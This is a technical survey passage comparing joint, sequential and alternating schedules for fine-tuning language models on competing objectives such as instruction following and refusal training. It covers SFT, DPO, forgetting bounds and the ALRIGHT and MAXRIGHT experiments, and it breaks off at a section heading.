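# Alternating versus joint optimization when fine-tuning language models on competing objectives

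## Joint, sequential and alternating training, and the terms needed to compare them

Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining, when a language model can already continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Most developers fine-tune for several objectives. For example, they may want a model to follow instructions but refuse harmful requests. One dataset pairs ordinary requests with good answers. The other pairs each dangerous request with a refusal, which the people labelling the data preferred, and a compliant answer, which they rejected. The datasets have no requests in common. Training on the ordinary requests makes the model more compliant, and some of that can carry over to the dangerous ones. Training on refusals can make the model reject harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process. Because both datasets train the same weights, the developer has to decide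 when to use each one.

Each dataset has an objective, which is either a loss to minimize or a reward to maximize on that data. Training consists of many updates. In each update, the software draws a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change) and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. A schedule determines which objective each update uses.

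### Three schedules on one scale

In joint training, every update draws on all the objectives. The developer can shuffle the datasets together, or compute one gradient per objective and average the gradients, as *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) does for supervised and reinforcement learning.

In sequential training, each objective gets one stage, and training does not return to it. *ACLArena* (2026) defines this for any number of stages. Stage *k* starts with the model from stage *k* − 1 and trains it on new prompts with a new reward, and the final stage before deployment is for safety.

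In alternating training, the developer switches between objectives and returns to each. The alternation is cyclic if the order is fixed. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a system that trains three objectives on shared weights. Each update trains only one objective, and the updates cycle in a fixed ratio. The stated reason is that the objectives can interfere and their gradients differ in scale, so adding them together risks instability.

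These three methods can be compared by phase length, the number of updates made on one objective before switching to another. Suppose the developer above can make 10,000 updates on each dataset. With a phase length of 1, training switches 19,999 times. With a phase length of 100 it switches 199 times, and with a phase length of 10,000 it switches once, which is sequential training.

Switching objectives after every update, at the other end of the scale, is close to joint training. Let θ be the weights, η the learning rate, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the two losses. A joint update on the sum moves the weights by $-\eta(\nabla f_1(\theta) + \nabla f_2(\theta))$. Two alternating updates move them by $-\eta\nabla f_1(\theta)$, to a point θ′, and then by $-\eta\nabla f_2(\theta')$. The only difference is that the second gradient is computed at θ′ instead of θ. Since the distance between these points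 is proportional to η, the two results differ by something proportional to η², which is tiny for a small step. After a phase of several thousand updates, however, the weights may have moved a long way, and the gradient of $f_2$ may be very different from what it was at the start. Drift is the distance the weights move during a phase or stage.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, alternate at random, using a biased coin flip to pick the objective for each update. The average update over coin flips equals the joint update. They alternate to save memory, because a joint update requires storing the computations for both losses at once.

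*Omni-Thinker* (2025) gives a more general definition: a schedule is any sequence of batches that uses every example in the pooled data exactly once. Drawing each batch at random from the remaining examples gives joint training, and finishing one task before starting the next gives sequential training. The two differ only in the order of the data. Most analyses cover only these two extremes, according to *Heterogeneity-Aware Dataset Scheduling for Efficient Audio Large Language Model Training* (2026), so there is much less theory about the schedules between them.

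Papers name these schedules inconsistently. Omni-Thinker calls the one-task-at-a-time schedule "curriculum learning", other work calls batch-by-batch alternation "interleaving", and Fernando and colleagues present their alternating method as a joint framework. Phase length is a safer guide than the label, but it leaves out some details, such as the share of updates each objective gets and whether the optimizer's state is reset at each switch. Common optimizers such as AdamW step along a running average of recent gradients, so when phases are very short, an update on one objective also partly reflects the other objective's gradients.

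### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The SFT loss is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the dataset, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. The loss falls as the given answers become more probable. SFT suits the ordinary requests in the example.

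The pairs of refusals and compliant answers call for something else. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a loss for such pairs, known as DPO. It compares the model with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from which training measures departure. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the log-probability that the current model gives to answer *y*, minus the log-probability that the reference model gives to it. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

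$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the difference affects the loss. The model usually equals its reference at the start of training, so both values of Δ are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 10 while lowering that of the compliant answer by 10, the loss drops to about 0.13.

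Two properties of this loss matter for schedules. The gradient gives most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, so a pair has less effect on training once the model ranks it well. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected one falls further. Some developers add an SFT term on the preferred answer to prevent this (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

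Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example answers, because the model generates its own. A reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Training is called on-policy when the answers come from the current model. RL usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer, over answers sampled from the current model. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere, and a larger $\beta$ keeps them closer together.

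*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of above-average answers and lowers that of below-average ones. The loss includes a KL penalty, and GRPO does not use a second network to estimate expected reward.

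The KL penalty acts on the prompts in the current dataset, and Fernando and colleagues argue that it therefore cannot prevent the loss of behaviour learned on other data. The penalty also depends on which model is used as the reference. DeepSeekMath's iterative variant resets the reference to the current model at the start of every round, so the penalty measures only the movement since the last reset. A developer who returns to an objective ten times has to choose between keeping one fixed reference and resetting it each time. With resets, the model can move far from where it started even if the penalty keeps the change in each round small.

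Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), lets fine-tuning use fewer computing resources. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to them. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Many of the controlled experiments on schedules use LoRA for this reason. Fewer trainable parameters do not guarantee less damage to old behaviour. In one test in *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

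Replay means mixing some data from earlier objectives into later training. Marek and colleagues either add a weighted loss on the old data to the new loss or put old and new text into the same batch. A language model can generate substitutes for its own training text, so replay doesn't require the original data. A sequential run that draws a tenth of each later batch from earlier stages is, in effect, joint training with very unequal shares of data from each objective.

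### Weighted sums and Pareto optimality

To say that one schedule beats another, a developer needs a way to compare models on two objectives at once. The simplest is a weighted sum, $\lambda f_1 + (1-\lambda) f_2$, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first objective. With λ = 0.75, an improvement in $f_1$ counts three times as much as an equal improvement in $f_2$.

A model is Pareto optimal if no objective can improve without another getting worse. The four invented models below are scored out of 100, where higher is better, and λ is the weight on instruction following.

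| Model | Follows instructions | Refuses harmful requests | Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | Weighted sum, λ = 0.75 | Pareto optimal among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 80 | Yes |
| B | 72 | 66 | 69 | 70.5 | Yes |
| C | 60 | 90 | 75 | 67.5 | Yes |
| D | 65 | 60 | 62.5 | 63.8 | No: B is better on both |

There is no good reason to choose D, but choosing among A, B and C requires a judgement about what matters. Pareto optimality is not enough to make that choice, since A is Pareto optimal even though it complies with half of the harmful requests. Model B shows a limit of weighted sums, because no value of λ gives it the highest score. C scores highest when λ is below about 0.57, and A scores highest above that. A rule that minimizes the larger of the two shortfalls from 90 would pick B, whose larger shortfall is 24, compared with 40 for A and 30 for C. Fernando and colleagues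 use a weighted rule of this kind in one of their two methods.

### Forgetting, oscillation and rigidity

Catastrophic forgetting, or forgetting for short, is the loss of previously trained behaviour while training on something else. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) measure it as the best past accuracy on a task minus the current accuracy. In their example, a model trains on four tasks in turn, and its accuracy on the first task after each stage is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Forgetting is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Measuring from the first accuracy of 0.7 would give 0.2 and hide the improvement from training on the second task.

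The baseline can also be the model before any of the new training. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline and counts any harmful drift in abilities, default behaviour or reliability. This broader definition includes changes that a test of factual knowledge misses, such as when a model keeps its scores in English but gets worse in other languages.

Oscillation is a rise and fall in performance as training switches between objectives. Suppose the model refuses 95% of harmful requests at the end of every refusal phase and 70% at the end of every instruction phase. Each instruction phase causes forgetting that the next refusal phase repairs, so the peak-minus-current measure is 25 points after an instruction phase and zero after a refusal phase. Over a long run, the important question is whether the swings shrink.

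Rigidity means that earlier training limits later learning. A rigid model may keep all its old behaviour but learn new behaviour slowly or not at all. Chaudhry and colleagues call this intransigence and measure it as the gap in performance on the newest task between a model trained on all the data together and one trained in sequence. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, study a related effect, loss of plasticity, in models that cycle through eight languages. After each cycle, they train a copy of the model on Vietnamese for a fixed budget, record how quickly its loss falls, and discard the copy. They also reset the optimizer at each change of language, so any slowdown must come from the weights.

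A strong penalty on departing from old behaviour reduces forgetting but, as Chaudhry and colleagues point out, tends to increase intransigence. A schedule may therefore forget less only because it has learned less.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Comparing the methods first requires matching total updates, which is difficult because a joint update that computes both losses does roughly the work of two single-objective updates. A joint run therefore uses more computation if the number of updates is equal, and makes fewer updates if computation is equal. The split between objectives must also match. When Fernando and colleagues set λ = 0.25 for preference training in the alternating run, they gave the sequential run three parts SFT to one part DPO.

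The runs being compared should train on the same examples the same number of times. Otherwise, a replay run may look better merely because it trained on more text.

Marek and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduce forgetting but require many more steps. A sequential run with a low rate in its final stage can therefore look stable for reasons unrelated to the order of its objectives. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) uses the same settings for every objective to avoid this problem, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does the same when comparing interleaved batches with both sequential orders. However, a shared setting may suit one schedule better than another, so tuning each schedule separately with an equal budget is a reasonable alternative. How the learning rate changes during training also matters. A single decay across a whole sequential run gives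 the last objective the smallest steps, whereas restarting the rate at each stage gives every objective large steps.

Changing the order of SFT and DPO can change DPO's reference model, which is easy to overlook. Fernando and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference when they run SFT first, but a model trained on the preferred answers in the preference data when they run DPO first. The two orders therefore minimize different DPO losses, and a difference in the final results combines the effect of order with the effect of the reference model.

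Finally, the results depend on when the developer tests the model. A test straight after a phase favours the objective of that phase, so in the oscillating example above a single test could give a refusal rate of 95% or 70%. Testing every objective at the end of every phase removes this ambiguity. A separate test is needed to measure how well a behaviour would survive if somebody later fine-tuned the model on their own data.

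## What mathematics proves about the three schedules

A model with a single weight, θ, is enough to show how the schedules differ. Give it two objectives:

$$f_1(\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2, \qquad f_2(\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta+1)^2.$$

The first loss is zero at θ = 1 and the second at θ = −1, so the objectives compete. Joint training with equal weights minimizes the mean of the two losses, ½(θ² + 1). This takes θ to 0, where each loss is 0.5.

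Sequential training takes θ to 1 and then to −1. At −1 the second loss is 0 and the first is 2, so the mean is 1, twice what joint training reaches. Longer stages don't help, because they only bring θ closer to −1. Like every value between −1 and 1, −1 is Pareto optimal, but it corresponds to giving the earlier objective no weight.

The second stage passes through 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, seven updates on $f_2$ take θ from 1 to −0.04, where the mean loss is 0.501. A developer who stopped there would get a good compromise from a sequential run. This is harder with many weights, because the weights move along the steep directions first and the path from one optimum to the other usually misses the best compromise.

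### The swing that alternation leaves

Now suppose training alternates between phases of K updates on $f_1$ and K updates on $f_2$, with a learning rate of η. Each update on $f_1$ multiplies the distance from θ to 1 by 1 − η, so a phase multiplies it by $r = (1-\eta)^K$. A phase on $f_2$ multiplies the distance from θ to −1 by the same factor.

Suppose training has settled into a cycle in which phases on $f_1$ end at +s and phases on $f_2$ end at −s. A phase on $f_1$ then starts at a distance of 1 + s from its optimum and ends at a distance of 1 − s. So 1 − s = r(1 + s), which gives

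$$s = \frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

From any other starting point, the deviation from this cycle shrinks by a factor of r in every phase. The run therefore always converges to the cycle, and further training at the same learning rate does not move it out.

| Phase length K | Swing at η = 0.1 | Mean loss at the end of a phase, η = 0.1 | Swing at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.05 | 0.501 | ±0.005 |
| 10 | ±0.48 | 0.617 | ±0.05 |
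| 50 | ±0.99 | 0.990 | ±0.25 |

With K = 1, alternation is nearly as good as joint training. At K = 10, the first loss swings between 0.13 and 1.10. At K = 50, alternation amounts to repeated sequential training, and each phase undoes almost everything the previous phase did.

The last column shows that a smaller learning rate shrinks the swing, which is about ηK/2 when ηK is small, but it also slows training. The influence of the starting point halves about every 7 updates at η = 0.1 and every 693 at η = 0.001. Developers usually start with a high rate and let it fall towards zero, slowly enough that the sum of all the learning rates still grows without limit. A rate proportional to 1/t, where t counts updates, meets both conditions, and θ then converges to 0 for any fixed K. However, the swing depends on the sum of the learning rates within a phase, so it persists if the developer restarts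 the rate at its high value whenever the objective changes.

Penalizing drift also shrinks the swing. If the loss in each phase includes an added term ½ρ(θ − a)², where a is the value of θ at the start of the phase, the swing is only 1/(1 + 2ρ), even when every phase runs until θ stops moving. For ρ = 10, that is about 0.05.

Long phases also make the relative weight of the two losses almost irrelevant, which this example doesn't show because its losses are equally steep. If the first loss is four times as steep, $2(\theta-1)^2$, the joint optimum moves to 0.6. At η = 0.1, alternating every update keeps θ near that optimum, between 0.57 and 0.74. With phases of 50 updates, θ still travels between −0.99 and 1.00, because each phase is long enough to reach its own minimum even when the loss is shallow. Tuning the weights may therefore have no effect when phases are long.

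### Two theorems about SFT and DPO

Fernando and colleagues prove results of this kind for SFT and DPO losses. They assume the language model is a softmax in which the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \phi_{y,x})$. The vector $\phi_{y,x}$ describes the prompt and answer, has bounded length and does not change during training. Both losses are then convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The assumption is exact only if training changes only the model's output layer.

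The theorem on sequential training covers T updates of DPO followed by T updates of SFT. It proves that for some datasets, the final model stays worse than the best compromise by at least a fixed amount, for any weighting λ strictly between 0 and 1 and however large T is.

The proof uses one weight, one preference pair and one SFT example. With the features they choose, the losses simplify to

$$f_{\text{DPO}} = \log(1+e^{\theta/2+5}), \qquad f_{\text{SFT}} = \log(1+e^{-\theta/2}).$$

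DPO pushes θ down and SFT pushes it up, and neither loss has a minimum at any finite θ. The equal-weight loss is lowest at θ = −5. Training starts at 0, and a long DPO stage takes θ below −10, where the DPO gradient is nearly zero and the SFT gradient is close to its maximum. In the SFT stage, each update moves θ up at least as far as the matching DPO update moved it down. The run therefore ends at or above 0, where the equal-weight loss exceeds its minimum by more than 0.25.

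This existence result rules out a general guarantee for sequential training, but it leaves open how often real datasets behave this badly. The conflict in the construction arises because a single weight must serve two different prompts, not because the labels contradict each other. Fernando and colleagues also looked for conflicts between the two real datasets in their experiments. They found some similar prompts with very dissimilar answers, but they describe this evidence as less conclusive than the toy example.

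Their second theorem covers their coin-flip schedule, which picks DPO with probability λ. With a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of updates, the expected gap to the best compromise is at most of order $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ for every λ and every pair of datasets that fits the softmax model. Ignoring constants, this bound is 0.092 after 10,000 updates and 0.014 after a million.

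Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is any method that steps along a random estimate of the gradient which is correct on average. The coin-flip method's average update equals the joint update, so it is SGD on the weighted sum $\lambda f_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}$, and its theorem is a standard kind of guarantee for SGD. Joint training on the same sum has a guarantee at least as good, because its gradient estimates are less noisy. Together, the two theorems support mixing the objectives finely over training on them in two long stages. They don't support alternation over joint training, and they don't cover phases of fixed length.

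Choosing the objective at random is not an advantage in itself either. In the one-weight example, flipping a fair coin before every update at η = 0.1 leaves θ wandering around 0 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\eta/(2-\eta)}$, about 0.23. Under strict alternation, θ swings only about 0.05 to either side of 0, and the excess loss is 19 times smaller. Fixed orders are harder to analyse because each update depends on where the last one left the weights. *Last Iterate Convergence of Incremental Methods and Applications in Continual Learning* (Cai and Diakonikolas, 2024) nevertheless proves that methods which take the objectives in a fixed cycle converge for convex losses in general, whether or not the objectives share a solution. Its bounds for the final model nearly match the best known bounds for the average of all the models along the way.

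### When one set of weights satisfies every objective

The outlook is much better if some setting of the weights minimizes every loss at once. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) study this case for linear models trained on a squared loss. Each objective, which they call a task, has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so infinitely many settings fit it perfectly. They assume that at least one setting fits all the tasks and run each phase to convergence.

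Every gradient is then a combination of the inputs in the current task, so the weights never move in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. Training therefore converges to the perfect solution nearest its starting point, which means that each phase projects the weights onto the set of perfect solutions for its task.

With two weights and one example per task, each task's solutions form a line in the plane, and the two lines cross at the shared solution at an angle φ. Suppose the model has just finished training on task 1, and its weights are on the first line at distance 1 from the crossing. Training on task 2 moves them to the nearest point on the second line, which is at distance cos φ from the crossing. Returning to task 1 multiplies the distance by cos φ again, so a full cycle multiplies it by cos²φ.

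At 60° that factor is 0.25, and five cycles reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. At 10° it is 0.97, and the same reduction takes 226 cycles. Forgetting depends instead on the model's distance from the first line, which is sin φ times its distance from the crossing.

| Angle | Distance multiplied per cycle by | Squared error on task 1 after the first phase on task 2 | The same after the tenth phase on task 2 |
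|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.97 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.19 | practically 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly aligned tasks cause little forgetting at first, but that forgetting lasts a long time. Tasks at intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after one pass, but it fades quickly. Evron and colleagues conclude that whether similarity between tasks helps or hurts depends on how often training repeats them.

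For two tasks, their formula for the worst case over all angles gives an average squared error of 0.125 after one phase on each task, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The error falls to 0.053 after two phases on each and 0.019 after five. So when the tasks share a solution, a second phase on each more than halves the worst-case error, even though every phase runs to convergence. In the competing example at the start of this section, phases that long would have restored the full swing every time. Geometrically, competing objectives are like parallel lines, so a model that projects back and forth between them never gets closer to both.

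With more tasks the guarantees are weaker. For T tasks in a fixed cycle, with d weights and k phases in total, Evron and colleagues bound the forgetting by

$$T^2 \min\{1/\sqrt{k},\ d/k\}.$$

The bound on forgetting goes to zero as the number of phases k grows, so forgetting under repeated cycles is never permanent in this setting. But it can take many phases to make the bound small. With three tasks, the bound that doesn't depend on d falls to 0.09 after 10,000 phases. With 100 tasks, it becomes informative, by dropping below 1, only after 100 million phases. Better analysis cannot remove the factor T², where T is the number of tasks, because some sets of tasks produce forgetting at least proportional to T²/k. For cycles that solve one equation at a time, *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (2026) gives strictly tighter rates than earlier work. These rates use properties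 of the particular equations, so they can be much faster than the worst case.

A single pass has no such guarantee. Evron and colleagues construct a long sequence in which each task closely resembles the next, so the weights barely approach the shared solution. Most tasks are also nearly at right angles to the final one, and by the end the model has forgotten nearly everything. Sequential training can therefore fail badly even when the tasks don't conflict.

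Similar results hold for linear classification, where each task is to put examples on the correct side of a boundary. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) proves that cycling through the tasks converges to weights that fit all of them, if such weights exist and each phase penalizes drift very weakly. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the forgetting within each cycle for gradient descent. This forgetting is negative when training on one task improves another.

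### Random and greedy orders

Choosing the next task at random removes the factor T². Evron and colleagues bound the expected forgetting by 9d/k, whatever the number of tasks. They also simulated 128 tasks designed to be bad for cyclic training, and forgetting was lower with the random order.

That bound still grows with the number of weights, so it is useless for a model with billions of them. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed this dependence in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*. They showed that training a task to convergence is equivalent to one step of SGD, with a step size of exactly 1, where the loss is half the squared distance to that task's solutions. Most existing theory of SGD required smaller steps, so they extended it and derived a bound proportional to $k^{-1/4}$ that depends on neither the dimension nor the number of tasks. The bound also holds, up to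 a constant, when training visits each task only once in random order. A single shuffled pass is therefore safe in expectation if the tasks share a solution and there are enough of them, though a bad order can still be disastrous.

Others have since improved the rate, as the table shows. The last column ignores constants.

| Bound for random order | Where it appears | Phases needed to reach 0.01 |
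|---|---|---|
| $k^{-1/4}$ | Evron and colleagues, 2025 | 100,000,000 |
| $k^{-1/2}$ | Attia and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 |
| $k^{-3/4}$ | *Last-Iterate Convergence*, 2026 | 464 |
| $k^{-1}$ | Dereziński and Dong, 2026 | 100 |

The third row is from *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026). *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) proves a rate of 1/k for tasks of one equation each. ChatGPT Pro completed the proof from an idea by Gemini Deep Think. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) had already reached the same rate by adding a penalty on drift, and it notes that no method for learning tasks in turn can beat 1/k in the worst case.

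Instead of choosing the next task at random, a developer could always train on whatever the model currently does worst. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, tested two such greedy rules. One picks the task with the largest error, and the other the task whose solutions are furthest from the current weights. Both beat random order on 50 synthetic regression tasks and on 50 image-classification tasks, where the model was a linear classifier trained on the output of a pretrained network.

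The proven guarantees, however, are stronger for random order than for greedy order. Tsipory and colleagues construct collections of tasks on which a single greedy pass ends with an average loss of almost 1/8, no matter how many tasks there are. When the distance-based rule can return to earlier tasks, the loss falls at least as fast as $k^{-1/3}$, which is slower than the proven rates for random order. They suggest starting greedily and switching to random order once the steps become small. In their experiments this kept much of the greedy order's speed, and the guarantees for random order still apply.

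Most of this matters little to a developer with only two objectives. Once a phase has converged, repeating the same task changes nothing, so a greedy rule simply alternates between the two. Random order is worse because about half of its phases repeat the task that the model has just solved. Randomness helps when there are many tasks, which a fixed cycle could arrange badly. The adaptive method of Fernando and colleagues does use a greedy rule for two objectives, but with single updates rather than converged phases, so the rule also determines how much training each objective gets. They prove no convergence theorem for that method, and in their experiments it oscillated strongly when it compared the losses only every 1,000 updates.

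### What carries over to deep networks

Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, cover both shared and competing objectives in one bound. They assume convex losses whose gradients change at a limited rate, and an objective drawn at random for each update. At ordinary learning rates, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected gap to the joint optimum after T updates is at most

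$$\frac{D^2}{\eta T} + \eta\,\sigma_\star^2.$$

Here D is the distance from the starting weights to the joint optimum, and $\sigma_\star^2$ is the average squared length of the individual objectives' gradients at that optimum. More training shrinks only the first term. The second disappears if $\sigma_\star^2$ is zero, which happens when the joint optimum also minimizes each objective separately. In the example with one weight, the two gradients at θ = 0 are −1 and +1, so $\sigma_\star^2$ is 1, and coin-flip training leaves an excess loss of about η/4 however long it runs. The learning rate therefore has to fall during training unless the objectives share a solution.

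The assumption of convexity does not hold for neural networks. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, such as networks of ReLU units without bias terms. It shows that, with a vanishingly small penalty on drift, training on one classification task after another is still a sequence of projections, but the sets of solutions now have curved and irregular shapes.

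If the solutions to one task form a straight line, and the solutions to another form a curve that comes close to the line, turns away and crosses it much further along, training that projects back and forth between them can stay near the close approach for ever, even though a shared solution exists. Schliserman and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can occur with only two tasks and four weights. They also prove that both cyclic and random task orders converge to a shared solution at a geometric rate if training starts close enough to one and the solution sets are regular enough there.

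Pretraining might well leave a language model close enough for this, but the conditions are hard to check, and the model's attention layers don't obey the scaling rule. The linear results apply to networks whose weights move so little that the output changes almost linearly with them. That is more plausible for a light fine-tuning run than a long one. For convex losses without a linear model, *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) bounds the forgetting in a single shuffled pass in terms of the amount of data and the similarity and order of the tasks, but leaves non-convex losses to future work.

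Two further limits apply even when the loss is convex. First, the bounds for long sequences are weak for real schedules, which often have only a few phases. With three tasks, the cyclic bound that does not depend on d is 2.8 after ten phases, although forgetting can never exceed 1. The exact results for two tasks are more informative. Second, the theorems on forgetting concern only loss on the training examples. A model could fit every refusal in its training data and still comply with a harmful request that the data did not include.

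The distinction between shared and competing objectives still applies to language models because it doesn't depend on the form of the model. A large network can probably fit both a set of ordinary requests with helpful answers and a separate set of dangerous requests with refusals. If one dataset rewards answering a borderline question and the other rewards refusing it, no network of any size can satisfy both. Capacity matters between these extremes, as the single-weight construction by Fernando and colleagues shows, so the same two datasets might compete in a small adapter but not in the full model.

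A long joint run is a rough test of whether one set of weights can serve both objectives. If it brings each training loss about as low as training on that objective alone, such weights exist, and returning to an old objective has a good chance of restoring performance lost under another schedule. If one of the losses stays clearly higher, the objectives probably compete within that model, though the joint run may also have failed to find weights that serve both. If they do compete, shorter phases and a falling learning rate can stop performance from swinging between the objectives, but the developer still has to choose how much of each to give up.

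## Experiments that alternate supervised fine-tuning with preference learning

The theorems on SFT and DPO assume a very simple model. Fernando and colleagues also compared the schedules by training LoRA adapters on two real language models, Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B. For SFT they used Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of instructions with answers that GPT-4 wrote. For DPO they used RM-HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers.

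The experiments compared four methods. One was sequential training, and another, "Mix", trained jointly on a weighted sum of the supervised fine-tuning and DPO losses, with weight λ on DPO. The other two, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, alternated between the objectives, choosing one for each update.

### How ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT choose an objective

ALRIGHT randomly chooses the objective for each update, using DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise. Phases are therefore very short. At λ = 0.25, SFT phases average four updates and DPO phases average 1.3.

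MAXRIGHT instead trains whichever objective is furthest behind. This requires an estimate of how low each loss can go, so Fernando and colleagues first train a separate model on each objective alone and record the loss it reaches. Each update then has four steps:

1. Draw a batch from each dataset and compute both losses.
2. Subtract the lowest achievable loss from each, which leaves a gap.
3. Multiply the DPO gap by λ and the SFT gap by 1 − λ.
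4. Update the model on the objective with the larger weighted gap.

Suppose λ is 0.25, the DPO gap is 0.4 and the SFT gap is 0.2. The weighted gaps are 0.10 for DPO and 0.15 for SFT, so the model trains on SFT, although DPO is further from its optimum. Subtracting each loss's optimal value matters because the two losses have different minimums. Even a very good model cannot predict every word of an answer, so the SFT loss stays well above zero, while the DPO loss can get close to zero.

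Computing both losses for every update is slow, so the main experiments do this only every 10 updates. In between, the software refreshes the recorded gap only for the objective it is training. The other objective's recorded gap goes out of date, and training may well be widening the actual gap.

The strong oscillation with a comparison only every 1,000 updates appeared on Pythia-1B, where a full run had at most 6,000 updates and therefore only about six comparisons.

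The stored gaps may explain why this happens. Suppose the weights are equal and a comparison gives a DPO gap of 0.30 and an SFT gap of 0.20. The model trains on DPO until that gap reaches 0.19, then switches to SFT. By then the true SFT gap may have grown to 0.40. Training must bring that gap below 0.19 before switching back, while the DPO gap grows unmeasured. Each switch requires a smaller gap than the last, so the phases tend to get longer until the next full comparison.

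### What the four methods achieved

Fernando and colleagues evaluated the Llama-3-8B models by win rate and MMLU score, both given as percentages. The win rate comes from GPT-4-Turbo comparing each model's answers with the preferred answers in the preference dataset's test set. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Measure | λ | Sequential | Mix | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
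| Win rate | 0.25 | 57.2 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 86.6 |
| Win rate | 0.5 | 65.6 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| Win rate | 0.75 | 59.4 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| MMLU | 0.25 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| MMLU | 0.5 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 73.4 |
| MMLU | 0.75 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 75.5 | 74.2 |

With equal weights, the sequential model's win rate is about 19 points below Mix's and 20 below those of the alternating methods, while the MMLU scores are all within a point of each other. Fernando and colleagues report one score per setting, without error bars. The win rates are consistent with a test of about 640 prompts, which would make the standard error about 1.4 points for win rates near 85% and 1.9 for those near 65%. The gap between the sequential model and the other three is far larger than these standard errors, but the differences among those three are not. The standard errors exclude variation between training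 runs, which only repeated runs could show.

It is less clear what the win rate measures. The sequential runs on Llama did SFT first and DPO second, so the sequential model had trained most recently on the same kind of prompts as the test, but it still did worst. More DPO did not steadily raise its win rate, and ALRIGHT had its highest win rate with the least DPO.

Differences in style probably explain this result. Fernando and colleagues print some sample answers from models trained with equal weights. The sequential model's answer to a question about what goes in a tackle box begins "Lures for fish. And stuff." The other three models give fuller, more orderly answers, much like those in Alpaca-GPT4. Since GPT-4 wrote that dataset and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the win rate may largely measure how much of the SFT style each model kept. The result would still be evidence of forgetting, but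 of the instruction data rather than the preferences.

The Pythia experiments are easier to interpret because they measure both training losses directly and cover both orders. When DPO came first, the final models favoured SFT even after five epochs (passes through the data) of DPO and only one of SFT. When SFT came first, the sequential models did better than the alternating ones on the DPO loss, but about the same or worse on the SFT loss and on the distance from the best values of both losses. Although the two orders use different reference models, in both cases the sequential model favoured the objective it was trained on last.

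### Was the comparison fair?

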